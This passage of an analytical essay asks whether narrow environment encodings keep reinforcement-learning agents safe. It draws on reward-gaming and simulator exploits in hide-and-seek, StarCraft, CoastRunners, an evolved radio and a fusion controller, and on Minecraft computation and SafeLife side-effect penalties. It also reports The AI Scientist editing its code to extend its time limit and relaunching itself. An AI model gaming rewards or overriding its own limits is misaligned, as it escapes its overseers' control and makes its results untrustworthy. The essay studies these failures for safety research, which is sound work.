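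The hiders lost a point for going too close to the walls after the preparation phase, and Baker and colleagues varied this rule. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after half as much training. When the penalty applied throughout the game, they still learned to trap the seekers, but it took twice as much training as under the original rule, and they did it differently, staying near the middle and pushing the seekers away with a long box.

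A similar failure occurred in a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, in which each soldier in a small battle is a separate agent. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which grow back. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to leave enemies with these shields alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. The parameters of the battle were irrelevant, because the designers' reward included repeated damage to the same shield.

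The interpreter also failed in early experiments on the same benchmark. The reward was rising, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and did the fighting. The designers had assumed that the agents would control their soldiers for the whole battle, but the software did not guarantee it. They fixed the rule at the boundary.

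The hide-and-seek simulator had a similar weakness. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the game, although Quanta Magazine described the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls.

When the interpreter is itself a neural network, the agent can exploit the network's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation, where monsters throw fireballs at it. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs fade as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will look good in the model and fail in the actual environment.

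All these agents broke an expected limit on behaviour while the generator's tasks stayed within bounds. The early version of hide-and-seek gives more support to defenders of narrow ranges, because it lacked a numerical limit on the size of the play area. Dharna and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's post and on Clune, report that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and so always won. Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* (2019) gives a milder version, in which hiders ran off with a box "in rare cases" if leaving the area carried no penalty. Whichever account is right, the researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it.

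The limit on distance did constrain the agents here, and defenders can fairly cite it. But it restricts where agents can go, not what the generator can vary. It also relies partly on a penalty. A hider can earn at most 1 point per step, so a 10-point penalty makes leaving not worthwhile, but an agent with more to gain might leave anyway.

Batra and colleagues were also wrong about a range when they trained the simulated humanoid that moved without its feet. Their algorithm, presented in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), collects many different ways of moving instead of a single best one. It sorts them by the share of time each foot touches the ground. In one jumping gait, for example, the left foot is on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%. The simulation normally ends an attempt when the torso drops below a set height,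 but they removed this rule to see what would happen. They had assumed that values near zero for both feet were unreachable, because a walking body needs to put its feet down. The humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, which gave values near zero for both feet.

The researchers misjudged which outcomes in the range a body could reach. Dharna and colleagues group this case with exploits of bugs in a physics engine, but their account mentions no bug, and a body can slide on its hips in reality too. The height rule would have prevented the behaviour, so restrictions can rule behaviours out, and they do so best when they apply to the behaviour itself. Limiting the terrain would not have kept the humanoid on its feet, because it could slide on flat ground.

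### Surprise and harm

A defender of narrow ranges can accept all of this and reply that the simulated cases harmed nobody. A seeker that rides a box into a fort changes nothing outside the game. If h measures harm outside the simulator, all of these runs had h = 0 and satisfied the safety bound. Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, told Quanta Magazine that it was hard to imagine an agent trained on Go or Dota "jumping out of the game" to solve real-world tasks.

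The objection is correct but limited. Surprise depends on what an observer predicted, not on whether people or things are harmed, so either can occur without the other. Some surprises are welcome. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designs quantum optics experiments from a fixed kit of laboratory parts. He allowed it two crystals that emit pairs of linked photons. Each pair could be in three joint states, so he calculated that four photons could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. The program found an arrangement with ten by setting up the parts so that either crystal might have produced all four photons. This uncertainty about their origin supplied the extra state. The program had used only the parts he allowed, but he had miscalculated what they could do. The result led to new experiments and revealed an unsuspected link between quantum optics and graph theory.

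Behaviour that is harmless in one setting can also be dangerous in another. Dharna and colleagues retell the story of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. They remark that this would be a concern if the agent were driving a real car.

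The surprises weaken the argument that narrow worlds are safe because their simplicity lets designers foresee what agents will do. The hide-and-seek researchers wrote a game with three kinds of action and a one-line reward, and they still failed to foresee two of the six phases. This should lower confidence in any safety case that rests on a list of expected behaviours. Surprises inside a simulator do not weaken a second argument, that the agents' behaviour does not matter because the simulator is isolated, but anyone who relies on this argument has to check that the isolation is real.

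In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on real hardware, a board of programmable switches that could connect transistors in different ways. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. They withheld capacitors, which normally set the rhythm, to force an unusual solution. They measured each circuit for two thousandths of a second and rewarded a strong output, the right frequency and a steady rhythm.

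One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The search had turned the circuit board's tracks into an antenna, and the circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers rather than oscillating itself. It scored well because those waves happened to be steady enough during the short test.

Two assumptions failed here. The reward was at fault because the score did not distinguish a circuit that generates a wave from one that picks it up, and the experiment was not isolated from the room. In a later article, Bird and three co-authors argued that the behaviour was possible only because the experiment had relaxed many conventional engineering constraints. That gives some support to the general case for constraints, but the kit of components was already restricted, and leaving out the capacitors pushed the search towards the radio. Signals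 from the room affected the circuit, but the circuit did not affect the room, so the expected limit on behaviour failed while the limit on consequences held. The case shows that a search can find a connection to the outside world that its designers did not know they had left open.

A nuclear fusion experiment came closer to causing harm. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed the physicists, who had spent years refining their own controllers. But it did so partly with coils intended for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No engineer would have used the coils this way, and nobody had thought to tell the agent not to. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalled that the physicists asked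 the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the system.

Of the cases here, this one most clearly exceeded a limit on consequences, although Riedmiller described only a risk of damage. The agent had a narrow task and controlled a fixed set of coils, but its reward did not account for strain on the reactor, and it was acting on a real machine. The researchers removed the auxiliary coils from the agent's controls and retrained it, and it then managed the plasma without straining the reactor. Unlike a parameter range, which limits the situations an agent meets, this fix limited what the agent could do.

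A restriction on actions also protects the other limits. In 2024, researchers gave The AI Scientist, a system of language models that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, two hours for each run. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit, once to four hours, instead of making the code faster. In another run, it made its script start itself repeatedly until it crashed. The researchers found these attempts easy to spot and patch. POET's walkers could not have tried to change the maximum gap width, because they can only send commands to four motors.

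## Minecraft and other fixed worlds that can compute

A walker in POET cannot fill in a gap or otherwise change its course. In the video game Minecraft, players can change nearly everything, because the landscape consists of cubic blocks that they can dig up and put elsewhere. Some kinds of block pass signals to one another, and people have built working processors in the game. The rules stay the same, and games differ mainly in their randomly generated terrain. If a world with fixed rules can contain a computer, nobody can tell from a list of its settings what might happen in it.

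A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can imitate any machine of the kind Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Such a system can run any program. Designers sometimes produce this ability by accident. The article *Minecraft (game)* on Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, notes that nobody meant redstone, the game's signalling system, to be a programming language.

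### Logic and memory from redstone

Redstone dust works as wire. It is either off or on, and an "on" signal has a strength of up to 15 that drops by one with every block it travels. A block called a repeater restores full strength and adds a delay of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Levers and buttons serve as inputs, and lamps, doors and pistons as outputs.

Three logic gates follow from these parts:

- OR: join two wires. The joined wire is on if either input is on. University of Maryland's *OR and NOR* adds a repeater to each input so that a signal from one cannot run back along the other.
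- NOT: attach a redstone torch to a block. The torch is normally on and goes out when the block receives power.
- AND: the game has no such part, so the player combines one OR with three NOTs, since A AND B is the same as NOT (NOT A OR NOT B).

MITRE's *Course Digital Logic in Minecraft* (2021) sets the AND gate as an exercise and explains it with an example about the weather. If you swim only when it is hot and sunny, you don't swim whenever it is not hot or not sunny.

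AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to build any logic circuit. A table can list the desired output for every combination of n switches. Each row where the output should be on gets an AND gate that responds to that row alone, with a NOT on every switch that is off in the row. OR then joins all the AND gates. For a lamp that should light when exactly one of two switches is on, this gives (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). The method wastes material, but it works for every table.

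A computer also needs memory, which comes from a loop. A NOR gate is an OR followed by a NOT, so its output is on only when both inputs are off. Connect two of them so that each feeds the other:

Q = NOR(R, P) and P = NOR(S, Q).

A pulse on S turns P off. With R and P both off, Q turns on. After the pulse ends, Q being on keeps P off, and P being off keeps Q on, so the circuit stores a record of the pulse. A pulse on R switches the circuit back. The Minecraft Wiki describes such circuits, called latches, as one-bit memory cells. The essentials of a processor are a row of latches to store a number, a logic circuit to calculate the next number from it, and a regular pulse to move the result back into the row. *EvoCraft* (Grbic, Palm and colleagues, 2020) mentions that players have built a working word processor in Minecraft. Players have also built an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console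 from the 1970s, which runs at about one frame per second.

Removing one of these parts would not necessarily remove the ability to compute. If a designer banned torches to get rid of NOT, a comparator could still provide it. A comparator subtracts one signal's strength from another's, so it acts as a NOT gate when it subtracts the input from a constant full-strength signal.

### Why "near" Turing-complete

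A Minecraft computer has a limited number of latches, whereas a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. With n latches, the computer has at most 2ⁿ memory states, and any program that needs more will fail. Strictly speaking, a computer in a finite world is therefore a bounded-storage machine, which is how Esolang classifies Minecraft.

Contributors to the Esolang wiki have disagreed about whether that classification is too modest. On the article's discussion page, *Talk:Minecraft (game)*, someone asked in July 2021 why logic gates would make the game Turing-complete when its storage is finite. Another contributor agreed and removed the label. In December 2024 a third restored it, with a design for storage that grows. A flying machine built from pistons and sticky slime blocks takes a cobblestone from a generator that never runs out, adds it to the end of a row of stones and flies back. The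 length of the row is the stored number, so each trip adds one. A second machine subtracts one by flying out and blowing up the last stone, and if it cannot move, the number is zero. A machine that can perform these three operations on two such counters can carry out any computation, because one very large number can encode everything written on a Turing machine's tape.

The contributor openly ignored the world's border, which the row of stones would eventually reach. A variant replaces the row with a pile of lit explosives, any number of which can occupy the same spot. This avoids the border, but the computer running the game must still track each explosive, and its memory is also finite.

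The two sides largely agree on the facts. The building rules set no limit on the size of a machine, but every actual copy of the game does. "Near Turing-complete" is accurate for Minecraft as people run it, and also for a laptop, which has finite memory too. The word "near" matters for the theorems below, but in practice finite memory does not restrict what kind of program the machine can run. Speed is a more serious restriction, since a signal that passes through ten repeaters takes at least a second.

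A world can also have this ability with hardly any settings. Consider a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible patterns, so a rule is a list of eight bits, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that one of them, Rule 110, is Turing-complete if the row is endless and somebody chooses the starting pattern carefully. An encoding with eight on/off parameters is about as restricted as a parameterization can be, yet it includes a rule that can carry out any computation.

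### Tasks that a list of settings leaves out

The safety bound had to cover every setting p in the permitted set P. Suppose one of these settings is a flat field in Minecraft with plenty of redstone. For every function f whose circuit fits in the field, there is a task "build a machine that computes f". With n switches and one lamp, there are 2ⁿ combinations of switches and 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. Eight switches give 2²⁵⁶ functions, or about 10⁷⁷. The row-by-row method builds any one of them with at most 256 AND gates, or a few thousand torches, so a moderately large field has room for any of these tasks, and they all share the same setting p.

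*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned a small part of this family into a benchmark called SciCrafter. One of its five task types asks an agent to make N lamps within a fixed area light up at the same moment when someone presses a button. Only N changes between difficulty levels, but the problem gets harder in jumps. Basic wiring may be enough for four lamps, while eight require a layout in which hubs branch into further hubs. Between 32 and 64, the builder has to understand that signals fade and that repeaters restore them, then balance the delays the repeaters introduce. Raising the limit on N from 32 to 64 would therefore add a problem that requires new knowledge, even though the designer changed only one number.

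An environment usually includes a reward, and the reward limits which tasks it contains. If an agent is rewarded only for finding diamonds, then its task is to find diamonds, and the 10⁷⁷ circuits it could build don't count as tasks. In SciCrafter, a task consists of an instruction, a starting world, a stimulus such as pressing the button, and a program that checks the result. Someone can replace the checking program without changing any of the world's settings.

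Researchers already produce tasks in this way. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) describes agents trained on automatically generated tasks in Minecraft. The training raised their success rate and carried over to worlds they had never seen. In Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026), the agent tries to make the world match a picture, such as one of a longer cobblestone wall than the one already there, so any picture of the game can serve as a task.

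### Predicting what a machine will do

A safety case for a world that contains computers would have to address what those computers do. There is no general method for determining this when the computers have unlimited memory.

A classic result about halting shows that no program can always predict correctly whether a program will ever stop. Suppose such a predictor, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H predicts a stop, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

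Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

These results also apply to a Minecraft world of unlimited size. A player could build a machine there that runs any chosen program and lights a lamp if the program stops. A method that always predicted whether the lamp would light would also solve the halting problem. The same is true if the machine sets off an explosive instead of lighting a lamp.

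For a finite machine, the question is answerable in principle. A machine with n one-bit cells and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states, so after 2ⁿ steps it must have repeated one. From then on it loops, so it will never do anything it has not already done. But 1,000 cells, or 125 bytes of memory, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, which is about 10³⁰¹. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would need roughly 10²⁶⁵ times the age of the universe to check them all.

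The theorems are less damaging to safety work than they sound. They rule out a method that works for every machine, but engineers can still prove things about a particular machine and refuse to use any machine for which they have no proof. Practical questions also usually have a time limit. Minecraft updates 20 times a second, so running a circuit for 12,000 updates shows what it will do in the next ten minutes. Prediction becomes difficult again when an agent can press buttons or rewire the circuit, because every sequence of actions leads to a different run. Hide-and-seek already had too many action sequences for testers to try, even though nobody could build a machine in that game that kept acting by itself.

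### Possible machines and likely ones

A world may be able to hold a computer, but this does not guarantee that anything will build one. Evolution in Minecraft has tested this, with sobering results.

Grbic and colleagues designed EvoCraft so that a search algorithm could place blocks directly, without an agent walking around and digging. It offers 254 types of block and three commands, which create blocks, fill a region with one type, and report what a region contains. The third matters most because it lets the algorithm score a structure by what it does after construction.

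Their first automated experiment evolved towers to reach a block of gold ten blocks north, ten west and ten up from the base. Each generation had 20 towers. The algorithm scored them by their distance from the gold, combined the best tenth to make new towers, and randomly altered one in twenty of the new towers. By the thirteenth generation, a tower had reached the gold.

The goal of the second experiment was to produce a machine that moves. Such machines can be small. One example from Grbic and colleagues has eight blocks and flies 17 positions in ten seconds. A neural network chose the block for each position, and the score was how far the structure's centre of mass had moved after ten seconds. In the best structures, it moved 0.2 positions and then stopped. These structures happened to have a power source next to a piston, which pushed some blocks aside once.

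The two tasks used the same world and rules, but their scores rewarded partial progress differently. A tower that is one block closer to the gold scores better, so small improvements add up. A flying machine with seven of its eight blocks in place usually does not fly at all, so partial progress usually goes unrewarded. Random search is also unlikely to find a working machine, since 254 types of block can fill eight given positions in about 10¹⁹ ways, before counting which way each block faces. Grbic and colleagues suggested trying algorithms that collect many different solutions and build on them, the family to which POET belongs. Their 2020 experiment used populations of ten, so it is evidence about simple search on a small budget.

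*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar contrast between what a world permits and what turns up in it. In this simulation, agents with neural networks evolve on a map where they must find energy to survive and reproduce. The map also contains robots that do not evolve but that agents can program by sending them messages. Lu and colleagues arranged a row of robots by hand so that each one applied Rule 110 to itself and its neighbours, wrote the result on the ground and moved forward one step. The simulation is therefore Turing-complete on an infinite map.

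They then let evolution run for 65,536 time steps with 128 agents and 32 robots. The agents came to eat almost constantly and made diagonal strips of fertile land. Robots travelled along the strips and helped produce food, but the strips later collapsed. The agents' actions gradually became more sensitive to messages, though with 256 agents this sensitivity stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues call the farming, tool use and communication rudimentary, and they expected the agents' programs to be simple at first. They also think hide-and-seek is not expressive enough, because its agents could never build advanced machines or communicate about mathematics. Defenders of narrow worlds can cite that judgment, although it is about what the objects in a world can do, not how many parameters its generator can vary.

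Reinforcement learning has gone further in Minecraft than evolution did. For years the standard challenge was to obtain a diamond, which requires wood, a crafting table and a series of better and better pickaxes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dreamer, the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without human examples or a curriculum. One of its networks learns to predict what will happen in the game, and another learns to choose actions by practising inside those predictions. The researchers gave Dreamer a point for each of 12 steps on the way to a diamond. Without these intermediate rewards, its problem would have resembled that of the flying machine. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find a diamond, while Danijar Hafner, one of Dreamer's creators, said it needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first,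 according to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, a reprint of a news story from April 2025.

A successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and let it practise only in its own learned imitation of Minecraft. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A person could complete 14 of 16 everyday tasks inside the imitation, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But the imitation stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, so a latch that was out of view for longer might not come back in the same state, and the imitation may be unable to compute reliably even though Minecraft can.

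Progress since then has been fast. Pantograph's agent, which has 4 billion parameters and learned mostly from internet video, fights monsters, searches for objects and builds structures to match goal pictures it never trained on. In April 2025 Jeff Clune called killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy, an even bigger target than diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four language-model agents killed the dragon in October 2026, in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

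Collecting diamonds and killing the dragon in Minecraft don't require logic circuits. The closest test of whether agents can build them is SciCrafter, where the leading language models of the time all levelled off at a success rate of about 26%. Stronger models have since replaced them, and part of the failure was not knowing what to investigate. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro hints about which aspects of redstone to investigate, without revealing the answers, its success rate rose from 26% to 52.5%. Agents do build less in Minecraft than it permits, but that gap depends on the agents, so it can't be relied on as a property of the world.

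Training in Minecraft has also produced the kind of exploit seen in smaller worlds. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent in an earlier OpenAI project found a glitch that earned the reward for making a crafting table without producing a usable table.

### Computing inside the game and acting outside it

A computer built in Minecraft has no more access to the outside world than a Minecraft door does. Redstone can switch lamps, move pistons and fire dispensers because the game connects it to them. No circuit, however large, can open a file or send an email unless the game's software provides a way to do so. Turing-completeness describes what a machine can calculate from its inputs, and it doesn't connect the machine to anything new.

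In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a logging library that Minecraft used. A player could make a vulnerable server run code of the player's choosing by typing a certain line into the game's chat. The attack needed no redstone and would have worked in an empty world, so restricting terrain or building blocks would not have prevented it. Engineers fixed the flaw by updating the library.

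The connections that people deliberately add between the game and outside programs deserve more attention than the circuits built inside it. EvoCraft's server accepts commands from outside programs over a network port, and the four agents that killed the dragon controlled their players by writing and running 2,783 programs. Those agents worked in a sandbox, and researchers could pause or stop the run at any time. The agents' ability to act outside the game depended on that sandbox, not on whether blocks in the game can form a NOR gate.

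### SafeLife: tiny rules and a measure of damage

Conway's Game of Life is a much simpler world than Minecraft. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together:

- a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours, out of eight, comes to life;
- a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies;
- every other cell stays as it is.

These rules have no adjustable numbers, and on an infinite grid they are Turing-complete. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turned them into a test for safe behaviour. The paper adds that patterns that compute are fragile, need a carefully chosen starting state, and are "vanishingly unlikely to arise from a random initial state". Its test levels measure 26 by 26 cells, which is too small for unlimited computation, though the pattern of living and dead cells alone has 2⁶⁷⁶ possible states, or about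 10²⁰³.

In SafeLife, an agent walks around a grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it adds in a blue area, or one point for each red cell it removes, plus a point for reaching the exit. Green patterns lie in between, and the reward ignores them. SafeLife tests whether the agent will leave them alone without being told to. Wainwright and Eckersley designed the reward this way because real applications have more possible side effects than anyone can list.

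They sought safety by measuring what the agent had changed rather than by restricting the rules. Patterns change by themselves, so comparing the final board with the initial one would not work. Instead, they ran a copy of the level without the agent for as long as the agent had played, then recorded the next 1,000 states. They also recorded the next 1,000 states of the board the agent had left behind. For each set of states, they mapped how often every position held a green cell. The side-effect score is the smallest total change needed to turn one map into the other, where moving a cell a distance d counts as tanh(d/5). Moving a green cell one step adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it five steps adds 0.76, and destroying it adds 1.

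The agents learned their tasks within two million time steps. At first their side effects fell by 30 to 50% as they stopped wandering, but after that they became more efficient without becoming any safer. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped somewhat on static boards but failed on changing ones, where agents tried to destroy the sources of new cells to keep the board as it was. With larger penalties, the agents did nothing.

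A better remedy came from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their penalty ignores how the board looks and concerns what the agent could still achieve on it. In state s, an agent that takes action a receives

R(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the ordinary reward, and Q estimates how well the agent could pursue some other goal after the action. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The other goal was essentially arbitrary. A network learned to compress the agent's view into a single number, and the goal was to make that number high. Turner and colleagues suspect that this works because wrecking a pattern makes many different goals harder to reach, so a penalty based on almost any one of them can discourage the damage.

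On the most chaotic of four tasks, where new cells kept appearing at random, agents with this penalty caused 39% of the side effects that ordinary agents did and earned 111% of their reward. On an easy task with still patterns, they caused 28% of the side effects. On a harder version of that task with more green cells, they caused 63% and earned somewhat less reward than ordinary agents. On the fourth task, the penalty reduced side effects by only about a quarter.

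SafeLife also gives some support to defenders of narrow ranges, since the density of green cells is a parameter of the level generator, and a level without green cells cannot have side effects on them. Walls can also contain patterns. If a wall stands at every third cell around the edge of a region, patterns inside can never spread into empty ground outside. A cell just beyond the edge touches at most three edge cells, at least one of which is a wall, so it never has the three living neighbours it needs to come alive. This proof covers every pattern that could form inside the region, including one that computes. It stops holding once the agent steps outside and adds a living cell, which can supply the missing neighbour.

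The learned penalty offers no such guarantee. Turner and colleagues tested their agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. They also note that agents can make damaging mistakes during training, before they have learned from the penalty. A safety bound has to cover those early policies too. It also has to cover individual runs, and an average of 39% still allows many in which the green patterns are gone.

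## Whether the encoding format itself sets the limit

A few fixed settings in Minecraft allow worlds full of computers, so the amount of information in the settings is a poor guide to what a world can contain. In the extreme case, an encoding with a single number can describe every environment that anyone could program.

### One number for every program

A computer stores a program as text and each character as a number from 0 to 255. Treating these numbers as digits in base 256 turns the whole program into one whole number. The characters of the tiny Python program 1+1 have the codes 49, 43 and 49, so its number is

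49 × 256² + 43 × 256 + 49 = 3,222,321.

Dividing repeatedly by 256 recovers the text. Turing numbered his machines in a similar way in 1936 and described a universal machine that could read another machine's description and imitate it.

An encoding could have one parameter, n, and an interpreter that runs program number n as the environment, or supplies flat ground if that program doesn't work. The generator could vary only this one designer-chosen quantity, but it could produce any environment that can be written as a program, including all of Minecraft.

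In the notation of the safety bound, an encoding offers the set of environments I(p) for all p in P. Suppose P is the whole numbers. If the interpreter I turns each number n into a gap n centimetres wide, the set contains only gaps. If the interpreter runs program n instead, the set contains every environment a computer can simulate. P is the same in both cases, so the limit comes from how the interpreter maps parameters to environments, not from the number or type of parameters.

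A defender of narrow ranges can reply that a range has a maximum. This does help. A program of 2,000 characters has a number about 4,800 digits long, so a maximum of 1,000 leaves room for little more than a single character. More generally, k bits can select at most 2ᵏ environments. But one of those few environments may be enormous if the interpreter already contains it. A switch that gives flat ground when off and Minecraft when on is a one-bit encoding. Apart from a small constant,

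shortest description of I(p) ≤ length of I + length of p.

When p is short, nearly everything in a complicated world must come from the interpreter, so that is where a safety reviewer should look.

A parameter's type looks even less informative when the parameter is a decimal, because the digits of one decimal between 0 and 1 can hold a text of any length. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) gives a smooth formula, built from a few trigonometric and exponential functions, that can reproduce any set of data, including images and sounds, when one number in it is adjusted. But that number needs enough digits to hold the data, and computers usually store a decimal in 64 bits, which is room for eight characters of text. In POET, each end of the range for gap width has 26 possible values, or less than five bits.

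The universal interpreter is contrived and gives no reason to think that POET is dangerous. POET's interpreter only builds obstacles, and anyone can confirm this by reading its code. But a safety case then has to cite that code, not just the small number of parameters.

### Any landscape, and only landscapes

Enhanced POET is nearly the reverse case, with unlimited parameters and a narrow kind of world. Rui Wang, Clune, Stanley and four colleagues replaced POET's list of obstacle sizes with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that describes a shape. To build a course, the software feeds the network each position x along the track and uses the output as the height of the ground there.

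Each node in the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function, such as a sine or a square. The first networks usually have no nodes between input and output, so they produce flat or sloping ground, for example h(x) = 0.1x. Mutations change the weights and sometimes add or remove nodes. A new sine node might turn the slope into h(x) = 0.1x + 2 sin(3x), which has hills. As the network grows, the hills can gain smaller bumps and cracks. A network of unlimited size can in theory express any landscape at any resolution.

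Each weight must stay between −10 and 10, so this encoding also consists of numbers within set ranges. These ranges do little to limit the terrain because the list of numbers can keep growing.

But the interpreter treats the output only as the height of the ground, with one height for each x, so a course cannot have a tunnel, an overhang, a door or a second walker. The robot's body and the reward are also unchanged. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that this encoding can describe any landscape and another research group's encoding can describe any maze, but neither offers a clear way to include more of the world. It proposed computer programs as the general solution.

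With the richer encoding, POET kept producing new, solvable courses for longer. The Enhanced POET team counted the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy when created and that a walker later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it rose almost linearly for 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. The team attributes the slowdown to harder courses that took longer to learn, and the original's plateau to a shortage of new obstacles.

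Enhanced POET also had a stricter rule for moving walkers between courses and a new measure of how different two courses are. The old measure compared obstacle sizes, which a CPPN does not list. The new one runs every walker on both courses and compares the rankings. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it may rank first among high stumps. The team tested each change separately with the old encoding. The new measure needed 82% more computation and the stricter rule about 20% less, but in both cases the courses were as varied and difficult as before. The encoding is therefore the most likely reason that Enhanced POET kept producing new courses for longer.

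Some of Enhanced POET's walkers learned to cross ground as irregular as dried lava and to brace themselves after falling from great heights. This supports part of the case for narrow ranges, since the old encoding had limited what walkers could learn. But these walkers still had four motors and ran in the same simulator, and their new skills endangered nobody. The team also expected the progress to end eventually, because obstacle courses would "succumb to [their] own finitude".

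### The same course as a list and as a program

Here is a course in POET's original format, with invented values:

- stump height: 0.4 to 1.2
- gap width: 0.8 to 2.0
- step height: 0.2 to 0.6
- number of steps: 3
- roughness: 2.1

The same course as a program could look like this:

```
def reset():
    course = flat_ground(seed=7)
    course.add_stumps(height=(0.4, 1.2))
    course.add_gaps(width=(0.8, 2.0))
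    course.add_stairs(height=(0.2, 0.6), steps=3)
    course.roughen(2.1)
    return course
```

Suppose these commands build obstacles exactly as POET does, and the rest of the program copies POET's physics, reward and stopping rules. A walker then receives the same readings and reward in both versions, so the same training would produce the same policies. Either both versions satisfy the safety bound or neither does, so translating POET's courses into Python would not make any of them more dangerous.

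The difference appears with the next change, because only the program lets a generator add a door or reward the walker for falling over.

Lehman and colleagues' experiments include a real example of such a translation, for robots rather than courses. In Sodarace, a simulated world, a robot consists of joints connected by springs, some of which expand and contract to make it move. The researchers wrote a Python program for a simple square robot. Running it produced a list of five joints and eight springs, which was all the simulator received. However elaborate such a program is, its output is still joints and springs. The researchers could still enforce numerical limits with this format. The commands available to the programs limited the strength of the springs and the distance between joints, to keep robots from breaking the physics engine.

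### Encodings that can express everything

Clune called an encoding Darwin Complete, by analogy with Turing-complete, if it could create all the environments that made evolution on Earth successful, and many more. His candidate was the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training material for a learner network.

Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, first tested the idea on recognizing handwritten digits. Training has two loops:

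1. The generator receives a set of input numbers and a label, such as "7", and outputs an image.
2. A learner with random weights trains on 32 batches of 128 such images.
3. The researchers test the learner on real handwritten digits.
4. They calculate how each weight in the generator affected the learner's error, working backwards through all 32 training steps, and adjust the generator to reduce it.

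The generator's images do not have to look like digits, and most did not. Learners trained only on unrecognizable images could still exceed 98% accuracy.

The claim that these networks can express any environment rests on a theorem that recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back into themselves, are Turing-complete. A large enough one could therefore, in theory, simulate any world a computer can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's proof, published in 1995, assumes numbers with unlimited precision, as does the trick of storing a text in one decimal. In practice, as Such and colleagues acknowledge, this may not be achievable.

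Their experiments covered much less than the theorem. The only reinforcement learning task was CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A learner that took a single training step on generated data scored about 190 out of 200. But the generator supplied only examples of situations and the right responses. Such and colleagues did not generate whole worlds for a learner to act in, and left that to future research.

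Generative Teaching Networks and POET both use a list of numbers as the encoding. POET's interpreter turns eight numbers into obstacles, while a Generative Teaching Network uses its numbers as weights and might turn them into anything. This makes the universal interpreter seem less far-fetched.

More recent systems have come closer to generating worlds with neural networks. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that practised in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network. The researchers trained the agent on urban scenes and tested it on natural ones, mostly with navigation tasks, and its performance improved on both. They present this as an initial step towards Clune's idea of a neural network that can simulate any environment.

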